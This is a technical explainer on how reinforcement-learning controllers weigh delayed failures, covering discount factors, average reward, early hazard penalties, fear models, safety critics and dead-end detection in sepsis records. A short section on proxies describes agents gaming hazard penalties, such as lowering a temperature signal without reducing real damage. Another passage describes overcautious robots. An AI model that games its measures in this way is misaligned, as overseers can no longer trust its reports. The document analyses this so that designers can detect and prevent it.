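Centring needs care when a failure ends the episode, because subtracting a constant from every reward then penalises each step that the episode continues. At γ = 0.999, the 500-step pump needs no breakdown penalty. Subtracting 0.8 from every reward reduces the value of the safe course to zero, while the fast course still earns 0.2 per step until the breakdown, so the pump then needs a breakdown penalty of about 130. The designer can avoid this by continuing the episode after the breakdown, so that the broken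 pump also receives −0.8 at every step.

### Testing γ on a fast hazard

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* compares γ values of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995, with ten runs each, for a simulated cart that balances a pole while moving quickly to a goal near the end of its track. The choice of γ made no significant difference to the return or the number of failures. A designer might conclude from such a result that the setting doesn't matter for safety.

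The settings for this task assume that a cart in an irrecoverable state fails within 10 to 50 steps. A failure 50 steps away keeps 36% of its weight at γ = 0.98 and 78% at 0.995. At 500 steps, it would keep only 0.004% and 8%, so the result gives no reason to expect that γ would matter as little for a slow hazard. The cart also had a separately trained safety filter, with its own discount factor, that replaced dangerous actions. No run in the main experiments had more than one failure, so the controller's γ could have made little difference.

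### Episodes that end before the failure

A larger γ does not help if the failure never happens during training. Suppose the pump breaks 500 steps after its first fast step, but every training episode stops after 400. The penalty never arrives, so even without discounting, running fast earns 400 and running slow earns 320.

Making the episodes longer than the time to failure is not enough either. In a 600-step episode, a controller with access to a clock can run slow for 100 steps and fast for the last 500. It earns 580, compared with 480 for running slow throughout. No penalty for the breakdown changes this, because the episode ends just before the breakdown happens. If the same policy controls a pump that continues to operate after step 600, the pump breaks.

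The training program should therefore treat a time limit as an interruption and add the estimated future return of the last state. This estimate will be wrong if the agent has never seen a worn pump break, so some episodes should start with pumps at different stages of damage. The agent can then learn about the last 100 steps before a breakdown in one episode and about earlier stages in others, so no single episode has to cover the whole delay. The cart's safety filter learned in a similar way, with many of its practice runs starting 10 to 50 steps before an earlier failure. The pump's state has to include its wear, or the agent can't tell a damaged pump from a new one.

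Wan and colleagues point out that short episodes can also hide the training problems that a large γ causes. An engineer may find that γ = 0.999 works well in tests on short episodes but causes problems when the system has to learn during continuous operation.

### Average reward

A discounted agent can keep postponing something costly forever. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot has to get from position 0 to position 5. Each step from position n costs n + 1, so the trip costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, while staying at 0 costs 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.9, the discounted cost is 10 for staying and about 11.4 for the trip, so the robot never leaves. An agent can put off an expensive repair for the same reason.

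One alternative is to maximise the *average reward* per step over an unlimited time,

ρ = lim (1/T) × (expected sum of the first T rewards), as T grows without limit.

Denis (2019) notes in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* that the order of the rewards has no effect on this average. A recurring failure therefore counts in full, however long it takes to develop. Suppose a new pump replaces each broken one immediately, at a penalty of P. Running fast earns 1 − P/N per step on average and running slow earns 0.8, so the break-even penalty is 0.2N.

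| Steps to breakdown | Break-even penalty, average reward | Break-even penalty, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 3,024 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 463,000 |

If nobody replaces the broken pump, its average reward is zero, and the controller runs slow at any delay without a penalty.

An agent that maximises average reward will still accept frequent failures if the penalty for each is small. Wan and colleagues trained the humanoid with SAC on a version of the task in which rewards after a restart also counted and each fall carried a penalty of 10. It fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps, compared with 1.4 times when its training objective stopped at the first fall, but it earned a higher average reward. When they raised the penalty from 1 to 100 in a further test, falls dropped from 215 to about 2 per 10,000 steps, while average reward before penalties stayed almost the same. These agents still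 trained with a discount, but the results show that a larger penalty can sometimes prevent recurring failures with little loss of other reward.

Average reward cannot account for a loss that happens only once, because a single loss divided by an unlimited number of steps is zero. If the first breakdown poisons a river and the owner then installs a stronger pump that can run fast forever, the average reward for running fast is 1, whatever the penalty for the poisoning, so the controller runs the pump fast.

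A second criterion, the *bias*, does count such losses. It adds up the differences between the rewards a policy earns and its long-run average reward. But it only decides between policies with the same average. In the river example, running fast has the higher average, so the bias doesn't affect the choice.

Georgiev and colleagues identify another difficulty, which arises when a robot repeats a task and receives a bonus for each completion. If the bonus is too small, the robot may prefer a loop that incurs little penalty but never reaches the goal. If it is too large, the robot may choose a shorter route with a higher penalty because it can then collect the bonus more often. For example, suppose one route takes 10 steps and incurs a total penalty of 10, while another takes 5 steps and incurs a total penalty of 12. With a bonus of 20, the first earns an average of 1 per step and the second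 earns 1.6. If the extra penalty represents damage, the more damaging route has the better average. Georgiev and colleagues show that the best policy for a single trip also has the best average only when the bonus falls within a certain range, which may not exist.

### Blackwell optimality

A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it is optimal for every γ from some threshold γ* up to, but not including, 1. Such a policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. It has the highest average reward and, among policies that share that average, the highest bias. Denis calls any γ below γ* myopic, which gives the word a precise meaning for each task.

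In his main example, an agent can stay where it is and earn a small reward e at every step, or walk H steps to a place where it earns 1 per step. Staying has the higher return whenever e is greater than γᴴ. The threshold is therefore γ* = e^(1/H), which approaches 1 as the walk gets longer. No single value of γ works for every task of this kind, and someone who doesn't know H can't tell whether the chosen γ is large enough.

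The pump has the same structure. Without a penalty, its threshold is 0.2^(1/N), which is 0.9968 for a breakdown after 500 steps and 0.99968 after 5,000. A Blackwell-optimal controller runs the pump slowly in both cases because it takes account of a delayed failure that permanently ends the pump's income.

Such a policy can still be hard to learn when the threshold is known. At γ*, the right and wrong choices can have equal returns, and just above it their returns differ very little, so a small error in the value estimates can reverse the decision. Denis shows that an agent trained with the correct threshold, and with values accurate to within any fixed error, may learn a policy that does not even have the best average reward. The designer therefore needs a γ clearly above the threshold, which brings back the training problems of a long horizon.

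Blackwell optimality also lets a permanent gain outweigh any finite one-off loss. In the river example, the extra 0.2 per step continues for ever and is worth 0.2/(1−γ) in total. As γ approaches 1, this total grows without limit, while the weight of the penalty never exceeds 1. For poisoning after 500 steps, the break-even penalty is about 330 at γ = 0.999 but about 20,100 at γ = 0.99999. A policy that is best for *every* γ close enough to 1 therefore accepts the poisoning, however large the finite penalty. If no gain could justify an outcome, the designer has to rule it out with a constraint.

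### Discounts that fall more slowly

The weight of a late failure can fall more slowly than exponentially. Under *hyperbolic* discounting, a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1+kt), where k sets how quickly the weight falls. With k = 0.01, the first step of delay reduces the weight about as much as it does under exponential discounting with γ = 0.99, but long delays reduce it far less.

| Delay | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Hyperbolic weight, k = 0.01 |
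|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 37% | 50% |
| 500 steps | 0.66% | 17% |
| 1,000 steps | 0.0043% | 9.1% |
| 5,000 steps | practically zero | 2.0% |

A designer now has to increase a late penalty roughly in proportion to its delay to keep its effect on the return fixed. Fedus and colleagues also show that this curve is justified when the process has a constant but unknown chance of ending and the designer's uncertainty about that chance follows an exponential distribution with mean k, because the probability of surviving t steps is then exactly 1/(1+kt). Like the derivation of exponential discounting, this one does not justify discounting a failure that the agent causes.

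Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent less patient than exponential discounting does. Moghimi and colleagues simulated an investor with an early goal and a later one worth twice as much. Over 30 periods, the investor was considerably more likely to buy the early goal under hyperbolic discounting. Which form is more patient depends on k and γ, so a designer should calculate the weight each one gives at the actual time to failure.

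Preferences can also reverse as time passes. For example, an inspection might cost 1 and prevent damage of 1.1 one step later. With k = 1, ten steps in advance, the inspection has a weighted cost of 1/11, or 0.0909, and the damage has a weighted cost of 1.1/12, or 0.0917, so the agent plans to inspect. When the inspection is due, it costs 1 and the damage counts for only 0.55, so an agent that recalculates from the present skips it.

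Moghimi and colleagues prevent such reversals by fixing the weights at the start of the task and letting the policy depend on the time. The agent then carries out the inspection it planned, but the same hazard counts for more later in the task than at the beginning. With k = 0.01, a failure 500 steps ahead counts 17% as much as an immediate one at the first step and 69% as much after 1,000 steps. The controller is most likely to damage the pump when the pump is new, and restarting the clock after maintenance would make the controller short-sighted again.

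Hyperbolic discounting also creates mathematical difficulties in endless tasks. The ratio of each step's weight to the previous one approaches 1, so repeated sweeps no longer shrink errors by a fixed proportion. The weights also add up to infinity, so a small permanent gain can outweigh any one-off loss, as it does under average reward. One remedy, which Moghimi and colleagues describe, is to cap the step-to-step ratio below 1. With k = 0.01 and a cap of 0.999, the weights follow the hyperbolic curve for about 900 steps and then fall exponentially. The weight of a failure after 500 steps stays at 17%, but the weight of one after 5,000 steps drops from 2.0% to about 0.17%.

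In practice, both groups approximate the hyperbolic curve by learning values at several discount factors and combining them:

weight at t steps ≈ w₁γ₁ᵗ + w₂γ₂ᵗ + … + wₘγₘᵗ.

Fedus and colleagues found that learning several horizons at once often improved a strong game-playing agent, even without hyperbolic weighting. Their method uses the same mixture of horizons at every step, so the agent's preferences can reverse. Moghimi and colleagues shift the mixture towards longer horizons as time passes. Across 50 Atari games, with three runs per game, their version beat the fixed mixture in 39, with a median improvement of 18%. The comparison shows the value of consistent preferences, but it did not test for delayed catastrophes.

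The mixture's horizon is no longer than that of its longest component. If the weights w are positive and add up to 1, and the largest discount factor is 0.99, a failure after 500 steps keeps at most 0.66% of its weight. Anyone checking such an agent should therefore look first at the largest γ in the mixture. The value estimates for that γ are also the noisiest and the slowest to learn.

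## Charging for danger before the failure happens

A designer can also leave γ unchanged and apply the penalty earlier, either when failure becomes unavoidable or at a warning sign. The discount then reduces the penalty little or not at all. For the pump that breaks after 500 steps, a penalty on the first fast step only has to exceed 19.3, the advantage of the fast course before any penalty, while a penalty at the breakdown has to exceed 2,944.

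For a delay of N steps, the early charge has to exceed

(f(1−γᴺ) − s)/(1−γ),

which is the break-even penalty multiplied by γᴺ. As N grows, γᴺ shrinks to zero and the charge levels off at (f−s)/(1−γ), the value of the extra output from running fast for ever.

| Steps to breakdown (N) | Break-even penalty at the breakdown | Break-even charge on the first fast step |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 6.6 |
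| 500 | 2,944 | 19.3 |
| 1,000 | 463,000 | 20.0 |
| 5,000 | about 10²³ | 20.0 |

A designer who sets the penalty slightly above 20 doesn't need to know how long the breakdown takes. This limit depends on γ, and is 200 when γ is 0.999.

Massiani and colleagues advise penalising an earlier stage of a failure for the same reason, since an earlier penalty is discounted less and can therefore be smaller. In their shelf example with a horizon of 1, a fall of 10 units of time required a penalty of about 43,900 at the floor, but a penalty at the ledge never has to exceed 2, however long the fall lasts. Penalising the agent at the ledge also removes its incentive to prolong the fall. But once the agent has incurred an early penalty, it has no further reason to limit the damage, so the designer should also keep a penalty at the failure if the agent can still affect how bad the failure is.

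Sometimes the damage can't be detected until later. The charge has to exceed 53 if a sensor first picks up a vibration 100 steps after the fast step, and 239 if the delay is 250 steps.

Charging too early wastes reward. Suppose the pump can survive 99 fast steps and the hundredth makes a breakdown inevitable. A charge of 20 on the first fast step makes the controller give up 99 harmless fast steps, which would have added 12.6 to the return. With the same charge on the hundredth step instead, the controller runs fast 99 times and then slows down.

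If the system has a safety filter that overrides dangerous actions, the filter's corrections can determine when to penalise the agent. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes making the penalty proportional to the size of each correction. In theory, the best policy never proposes an action that needs correcting, but in practice the result depends on the weight of the penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) tested different intervention penalties in a simulated cheetah task and found that larger ones made the trained agent safer but lowered its return. Any nonzero penalty was enough when the interventions came from a controller that plans with a model, but the penalty had to be fairly large when they came from simple heuristic rules.

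### Intrinsic fear

Without a filter, the agent can learn to recognise danger from past failures. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) presents such a method, designed to stop agents from forgetting past catastrophes. A deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return of each action, learns from recent experience. Once it avoids a catastrophe, examples of it disappear from the training data. The network then forgets the danger, and the agent repeats the mistake. A large penalty doesn't prevent this, because the network forgets the penalty too.

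Their method adds a second network, the *fear model*:

1. After a catastrophe, the program stores the last k states before it in a danger buffer. States that the agent passed more than k steps earlier go into a safe buffer. The number k is the *fear radius*.
2. After every action, the program trains the fear model F on equal numbers of states from the two buffers. F estimates the probability of a catastrophe within k steps.
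3. The program subtracts λF(s′) from the usual learning target, where s′ is the next state. The target becomes r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′), where Q is the estimated return and the maximum is over the next actions a′.
4. The weight λ, called the *fear factor*, rises gradually from zero to its full value.

Lipton and colleagues compared this with an ordinary DQN on two simple control tasks and three Atari games, counting every lost life in the games as a catastrophe.

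| Task | Fear radius | Result with intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker: stand as high as possible on a hill without falling off | 5 | No more deaths after at most 14 runs, while the ordinary DQN kept dying |
| Cart-Pole: balance a pole on a cart | 20 | Far better than the ordinary DQN |
| Seaquest | 5 | Higher score, about as many deaths |
| Asteroids | 5 | Higher score, fewer deaths |
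| Freeway | 5 | Learned quickly, while the ordinary DQN never scored |

They also tried replaying catastrophes to the DQN more often, but this didn't improve on the ordinary version.

The fear radius has to reach back to a point where the agent can still avoid the failure. On Cart-Pole, Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius, and some runs still had many failures. In those runs, the fear model reacted only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. In the better runs, the model often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, which may have helped the agent tell mild danger from certain failure.

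For the pump with a 500-step delay, suppose the fear model outputs 1 at each of the last k steps and 0 before that, and the breakdown carries no other penalty. The fear factor then has to exceed these values:

| Fear radius k | Smallest sufficient λ |
|---|---|
| 5 | 571 |
| 20 | 132 |
| 100 | 17 |
| 250 | 2.6 |
| 500 | 0.195 |

A radius of 20 also puts the first 480 steps of damage into the safe buffer, so the program trains the fear model to treat a doomed pump as safe. A radius that is too long causes the opposite error. If the pump ran slowly for 300 steps before its first fast step, a radius of 800 labels all those harmless steps as dangerous.

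Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards are between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in the danger zone with probability at most ε, an agent that maximises the reward altered by the fear term loses at most λε in average reward per step. For ε = 1%, that limit is 0.005 at λ = 0.5, the value they used for the Atari games, and 0.4 at λ = 40, the value they used for Adventure Seeker. The guarantee is therefore weak for jobs that require working close to danger.

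### Subtracting the predicted risk of an action

Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, estimate the risk of each action in each state. It is hard to collect examples of safe actions, because an action that looks safe may lead to a failure later. They therefore train a classifier to distinguish examples that led to an unsafe state from examples drawn at random from all runs. If the classifier's output is F, which they restrict to values between 0 and 0.5, the predicted risk is

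p = F/(1−F).

The agent receives r − λp instead of r. The program also stops a run when the predicted risk of the next action exceeds a threshold η, which was 0.9 in the experiments.

They prove that λ is large enough if

λ > (1−γᴴ)(r_max − r_min) / (ηγᵀ(1−γᴴ⁻ᵀ)).

Here H is the length of a run that ends in failure, and T is the number of steps before the predicted risk reaches η. The proof requires the best possible unsafe run to earn less reward than the worst safe run of the same length. It assumes that risk rises linearly from its initial value p₀ to 1 at the failure, which gives T = H(η−p₀)/(1−p₀), rounded down. It omits all penalties before step T and counts every later one as λη.

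For the pump with p₀ = 0 and η = 0.9, the bound is about 51 for a 500-step delay and 2,970 for 1,000 steps. These values are much higher than necessary because they leave out the small charges close to the decision, which discounting barely reduces. If the predicted risk rises in a straight line and all the charges are counted, a λ of about 1 is enough for 500 steps and about 2 for 1,000. If the classifier recognises the damage immediately, 0.195 is enough for 500 steps.

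The published algorithm is unlikely to recognise the danger as early as the pump's first fast step, because it stores only the last state and action before each violation as an unsafe example. For the pump, that is the moment before the breakdown. The program also raises λ whenever a longer unsafe run increases the bound, so a slow failure could attach a very large penalty to a poorly placed warning.

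Zhang and Guo tested the method on the four simulated robots that Thomas and colleagues had used. Over three runs per robot, it performed about as well as SMBPO, without needing a model that predicts the robot's movements. It did better on the hopper and the humanoid and slightly worse on the ant and the cheetah, where it needed more unsafe examples at the start. Two other methods without a predictive model earned much less reward and caused more violations. The tests again covered only fast failures.

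Honari, Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, scale the reward by the risk instead of subtracting the risk from it. They multiply each positive reward by 1 − λQ and each negative reward by λQ, where Q is a safety critic's estimate of the discounted probability of failure. They also keep a penalty for the failure itself. On seven simulated robot tasks, their method had considerably fewer violations than six others, with similar or higher returns. But the critic has its own discount factor. If that is also 0.99, Q is only about 0.0066 for a pump 500 steps from breaking, so with λ = 1 the controller keeps more than 99% of the reward for running fast.

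### Charging for heat

When engineers understand how a hazard develops, they can hand-write a penalty that applies before the failure. The motors of walking robots are a good test because they overheat slowly. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot that shut down after 19 minutes when it carried 5 kg at 1 metre per second. At 50 time steps a second, that is 57,000 time steps. With γ = 0.99, discounting from the start of the run would multiply a penalty for the shutdown by about 10⁻²⁴⁹.

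Penalizing a motor's current temperature only partly solves the problem. An extra 10 watts of heat raises the temperature by about half a degree in 20 seconds, which is longer than a typical training run for such a robot, but it raises the temperature at which the motor eventually settles by about 20 degrees. Ségas and colleagues therefore penalize the predicted final temperature. They average each joint's torque and speed over about a second, then use a thermal model to calculate where each motor's temperature would settle if the robot kept walking that way. The penalty depends mostly on the hottest motors, since one overheated motor is enough to stop the robot.

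With this penalty, the robot walked for 174 minutes until its battery ran out. Its hottest motor stayed 14 degrees below the shutdown temperature, even though the room was 4 degrees warmer than in the 19-minute test. The agent never received a temperature reading, because the penalty had already taught it to walk in a way that produced less heat.

*Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses measured temperatures instead. Its reward includes a penalty when a motor heats up too fast, and the permitted rate falls as the motor approaches its limit of 60 °C. Training runs lasted only 20 seconds, so many began with motors already near the limit. The robot carried 3 kg for over 27 minutes, compared with about 7 minutes without the penalty.

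*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to constrained reinforcement learning. Its method adds a penalty as the policy approaches a constraint's limit, because methods that react only after a violation can overshoot and oscillate.

### The same hazard as a potential

A designer could instead represent the hazard with potential-based shaping, but the break-even penalty would still be 2,944. With a potential of −20 for a working pump that has run fast and 0 otherwise, the controller loses 19.8 on its first fast step, but later shaping rewards, after discounting, fully offset that loss by the time the pump breaks.

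If the charge of 20 is a plain cost, it is permanent and makes the slow course better. A potential can only help the agent learn sooner which course is better under its existing penalties. It is useful when the failure penalty is large enough but the agent has trouble learning from it.

An error in the hazard term does less harm if the term is a potential than if it is a plain penalty. If the designer wrongly gives a safe state a low potential, later shaping rewards cancel the deduction and the best policy stays the same. A plain penalty on a safe state permanently reduces the value of going there, so the designer needs a more accurate measure of danger to use one.

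### Hazards missing from the data

All the learned methods need examples of danger. If the training runs end before any pump breaks, the fear model's danger buffer stays empty, and the predicted risk gives no warning of the first real breakdown. After some breakdowns, a designer can plot the predicted risk over the time leading up to each one. If the risk rises only just before the breakdown, the penalty comes too late, as on Cart-Pole.

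Someone who knows the hazard can provide examples of it in advance. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a few short image sequences that represent danger. The agent receives a negative reward when its recent observations resemble them, so it can learn to avoid death without dying first. The method depends on the examples resembling the hazard the agent will meet.

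Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, tested what happens when the hazards change. They trained simulated cars on one route for 1,000 episodes and then moved them to another with different roads and new kinds of vehicle. An ordinary agent had more collisions after the change, and so did an earlier fear-based agent, whose learned fear signal had not prepared it for the new route.

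Their own agent combines the predicted chance of a violation with the uncertainty of that prediction, and subtracts the result from its value estimates. When this fear signal is too high, an expert policy takes over the car, and the agent learns from what the expert does. The agent lost less performance on the new route than the others did and recovered faster, but the expert had already trained on that route, which gave the method knowledge the other agents lacked. In separate tests on recorded traffic that Hu and colleagues had made more dangerous, the new agent collided in 13.2% of unfamiliar scenarios, the earlier fear-based agent in 29.0% and the ordinary agent in 43.8%.

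### False alarms

False alarms lower the value of the safe course. Let p be the predicted risk for a pump that has run fast and q the predicted risk for one that has not, with a charge of λ times the risk at every step. For a 500-step delay, the controller runs slowly only if

λ > 0.193/(0.993p − q).

With a perfect predictor (p = 1 and q = 0), λ again has to exceed 0.195. If the predictor barely separates fast steps from slow ones, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, λ has to exceed about 2. A slow step then earns 0.8 minus a charge of 1.0, or −0.2, so the controller turns the pump off if it has an off switch and the predictor assigns no risk to a pump that is off. If p and q are equal, no λ makes the controller choose slow over fast.

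Hu and colleagues still penalize the failure itself, and their formula for the penalty allows for fear being highest on the safe course and lowest on the dangerous one. For the pump, this adds 152λ to the penalty of 2,944 that would be needed without the fear term.

In training, excessive penalties for danger show up as low returns, few failures and high predicted risk in situations that never lead to harm. On two simulated tasks in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents kept violating their limits when the penalty weight was 0 or 0.1, and failed to learn the task when it was 10. Zhang and Guo's early stopping can make a false alarm permanent, because the agent never continues far enough to find out that the situation was harmless.

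The robots that Qian and colleagues trained were also overcautious. According to Ségas and colleagues, the robots walked cautiously even when their motors were cool, which caused problems on slopes and stairs. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) attributes this kind of behaviour to the high weights that designers give to temperature penalties. Its remedy is to train an ordinary walking policy first, then a second policy that adjusts the first one's actions according to the motors' temperature. Ségas and colleagues similarly introduced their heat penalty only after the robot had learned to cross difficult ground. Even so, the weight they chose increased the robot's speed error on stairs by 18% to 19%. A higher weight also made the robot follow commands less accurately on other ground, and added only a few degrees of safety margin.

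### Proxies that the agent can game

A hazard term usually measures a sign of danger, and the agent may reduce the sign without reducing the danger. If the designer penalizes the pump's controller for motor temperature, the controller might run the motor fast in short bursts and let it cool in between, even though every burst damages the bearings.

Ségas and colleagues had to prevent two such problems. In their thermal model, a faster robot cools better, so the agent could have lowered its predicted temperatures by walking faster than instructed. They therefore calculated the cooling from the commanded speed instead of the actual speed. They also chose not to penalise temperature differences between motors, because an agent can reduce those differences by heating the cool motors.

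Gaming typically shows up as a hazard penalty that falls during training while the number of real failures stays the same. To detect it, the designer has to count failures separately from the reward and run some tests long enough for slow failures to occur. Ségas and colleagues ran tests this long, letting the robot walk until it overheated or its battery ran out.

Designers can narrow down the cause of each failure by checking the predicted risk at the decision that led to it. If the risk was low, the agent has found a way around the measure or the measure never covered that hazard. If it was high, the agent chose the dangerous course because it still earned more reward after the penalty, and the designer should increase λ. That may have happened on Seaquest, where Lipton and colleagues suspect that their agent was trading lives for points.

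## Estimating danger separately, with its own horizon

When a designer subtracts predicted risk from the reward, a large enough gain can still outweigh the danger. The designer can instead use the risk estimate to restrict which actions the agent may take. A throughput bonus then can't make a pump breakdown acceptable, and the designer doesn't need to calculate a break-even penalty.

The danger estimate comes from a *safety critic*, a network that predicts how likely each action is to end in failure, without using the task reward. The safety critic can have its own discount factor, the *risk discount* γ_risk. The designer can set γ_risk closer to 1 and leave the agent's γ at 0.99, so the whole agent doesn't have to be trained over a longer horizon. A long horizon also causes fewer numerical problems for a safety critic, because a probability of failure stays between 0 and 1 at any horizon.

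### Two policies

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, divide the agent into a task policy, which maximises reward and ignores safety, and a recovery policy, which minimises risk. They argue that a single policy learns poorly when it has to explore and avoid danger at once. At each step:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The safety critic estimates the risk of that action.
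3. If the risk exceeds a threshold ε_risk, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.
4. The program trains the task policy as if its own proposal had led to the result.

Because of the last step, the task policy learns that dangerous proposals gain nothing. If the critic blocks every fast step on the pump, proposing a fast step earns 0.8, the same as proposing a slow one. When Thananjeyan and colleagues left out the last step, the agent rarely completed its task.

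The critic learns from the recursion

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1−c) γ_risk E[Q_risk(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if the state s is a failure and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over possible next states s′ and actions a′. Each run ends at its first failure, so with γ_risk = 1 the result is the probability that the agent ever fails. With a lower risk discount, a failure t steps away counts for only γ_risk to the power of t.

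Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, such as lifting a block without toppling its neighbours, and on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. They first trained the critic on recorded examples of failures. In simulation, the method's ratio of successes to failures was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method, and on the robot it was three times as high.

### How a risk discount hides slow failures

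A safety critic with γ_risk = 0.95 rates a certain failure 100 steps away at 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. With the alarm threshold at 10%, the alarm sounds only when the failure is at most 44 steps away. The general limit is

ln ε_risk / ln γ_risk

steps. For the pump that breaks after 500 steps, the alarm would come 456 steps after the controller could last have prevented the breakdown.

A discounted estimate also combines probability and delay in one number, so the operator can't tell whether a value of 0.6% means that failure is certain in 100 steps or that it has a 0.6% chance of happening now.

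The settings in Recovery RL give very short warnings:

| Task | Risk discount | Alarm threshold | Longest warning of a certain failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.5 | 15% | 2 steps |
| Open navigation, easier layout | 0.8 | 30% | 5 steps |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm, recovery by planning | 0.85 | 25% | 8 steps |
| Surgical robot | 0.55 | 5% | 5 steps |

These settings suit collisions that happen within a few steps of the mistake. Thananjeyan and colleagues report that a larger risk discount gives the critic more information about future failures, but that if the value is too large, the critic assigns high risk to so many states that it no longer separates safe from unsafe ones.

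They also checked which policy was in control when failures happened. In the maze, the recovery policy had already taken over in 83% to 86% of failures, and in the basic block-lifting task in 95% to 98%. They find this encouraging, because a system that predicts failures it can't prevent could still call a human. But they acknowledge that this count includes failures where the critic raised the alarm too late for the recovery policy to help. The same figures could therefore mean that a few steps of warning were not enough.

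### Setting the alarm from the time to failure

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, show how to choose a threshold that catches every irrecoverable state. Suppose failure follows within H steps of entering such a state. The discounted risk in that state is then at least γ_risk to the power of H−1, whatever the agent does. An action that leads there has a risk of at least γ_risk to the power of H. If the best recovery policy controls the system from a safe state, the risk is exactly zero. The alarm threshold can therefore be

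ε_risk = γ_risk^H.

| Risk discount | Threshold for H = 500 |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.99 | 0.66% |
| 0.999 | 61% |

In theory all three settings protect the system equally well, but a network with errors of one percentage point can't use the first two thresholds, because its errors in safe states would exceed them. At 0.999 the threshold is well above those errors. The proof also assumes that outcomes don't depend on chance. When they do, safe states can have a small risk too, and a low threshold would set off the alarm there.

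The critic's estimate also depends on which policy it assumes will act. Zhang and colleagues compare the agent to a beginner who drives off narrow roads several times and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous, though the beginner could practise there safely with an expert ready to take the wheel. Recovery RL's critic predicts what happens if the agent continues with its current behaviour, including a task policy that has not yet learned to avoid obstacles, whereas Zhang and colleagues' critic predicts what happens if the recovery policy takes over. They prove that this permits at least as many policies at the same threshold.

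This difference matters more at long horizons, because an unskilled agent eventually hits a wall from almost anywhere in a maze. It may partly explain why high risk estimates spread so widely in Recovery RL when the risk discount was large.

### A risk estimate without a discount

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) remove the discount altogether in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*. Their method, Dead-end Discovery, looks for dead ends and for treatments likely to lead to them. A dead end here is a state from which no sequence of treatments can save the patient.

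One network, the D-network, learns from a reward of −1 when the patient dies and 0 at every other step, with γ = 1. Every course of treatment from a dead end has a return of exactly −1, whether death comes after one step or a thousand. The value Q_D(s, a) of giving treatment a in state s therefore lies between −1 and 0, and −Q_D is the lowest possible probability of death after that treatment. Fatemi and colleagues prove that

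−Q_D(s, a) = P_D + F_D + M_D,

where P_D is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead end, F_D is the probability that it leads to immediate death, and M_D is the probability that the patient avoids both but dies later despite the best possible treatment.

They limit how often a policy π may choose each treatment:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a).

If a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to a dead end, Q_D is at most −0.8, so the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. On the pump, a fast step has a value of −1 and a slow one 0, so the rule forbids the first fast step completely. This doesn't require setting a penalty or knowing how long the breakdown takes.

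The rule limits each decision, but small risks can still add up. Suppose one action is safe and another has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. The rule allows the policy to choose the risky action 99% of the time. If it does so for 100 steps, it has about a 63% chance of entering a dead end. There, the rule sets the limit for every action to zero, so no policy can obey it. A designer who wants to limit the total risk must also set a limit for the whole run.

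A second network, the R-network, learns from a reward of +1 for recovery, also with γ = 1. Its value is the highest possible probability of recovery. Fatemi and colleagues use it to confirm the D-network's warnings, since both networks make errors.

They first tried the method in a small grid world where an agent can wander through dead ends for a random number of steps before it dies. Even before training had fully converged, thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 separated nearly all the dead ends from the other states.

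### Sepsis records

Fatemi and colleagues then applied the method to hospital records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. The records contained 44 measurements, grouped into four-hour steps, and 25 treatment choices, one for each combination of five dose levels of intravenous fluid and five of drugs that raise blood pressure. They kept 20% of the patients for testing.

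The program judged a patient's state by the median value over all 25 treatments, because the highest value was more likely to be an error. It raised a red flag when this median fell below −0.25 for the D-network and below 0.75 for the R-network. A D-network value of −0.25 corresponds to an estimated 25% chance of death, so a red flag does not prove that the patient has reached a dead end.

The main findings concern patients who later died:

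- The method identified more than 12% of the treatments they received as reducing their chances of survival 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6%.
- It judged that 2.7% of them had already entered a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2%.
- About a third stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

Among 151 patients examined more closely, the estimated values began to worsen 4 to 8 hours before the first flag. Until then, patients who lived and patients who died had similar values and similar scores on a standard measure of organ failure. Fatemi and colleagues describe the result as detecting deterioration 4 to 8 hours ahead of clinical interventions. But their plots also show doses rising sharply when the values began to worsen, so it is unclear how much extra time doctors would have gained.

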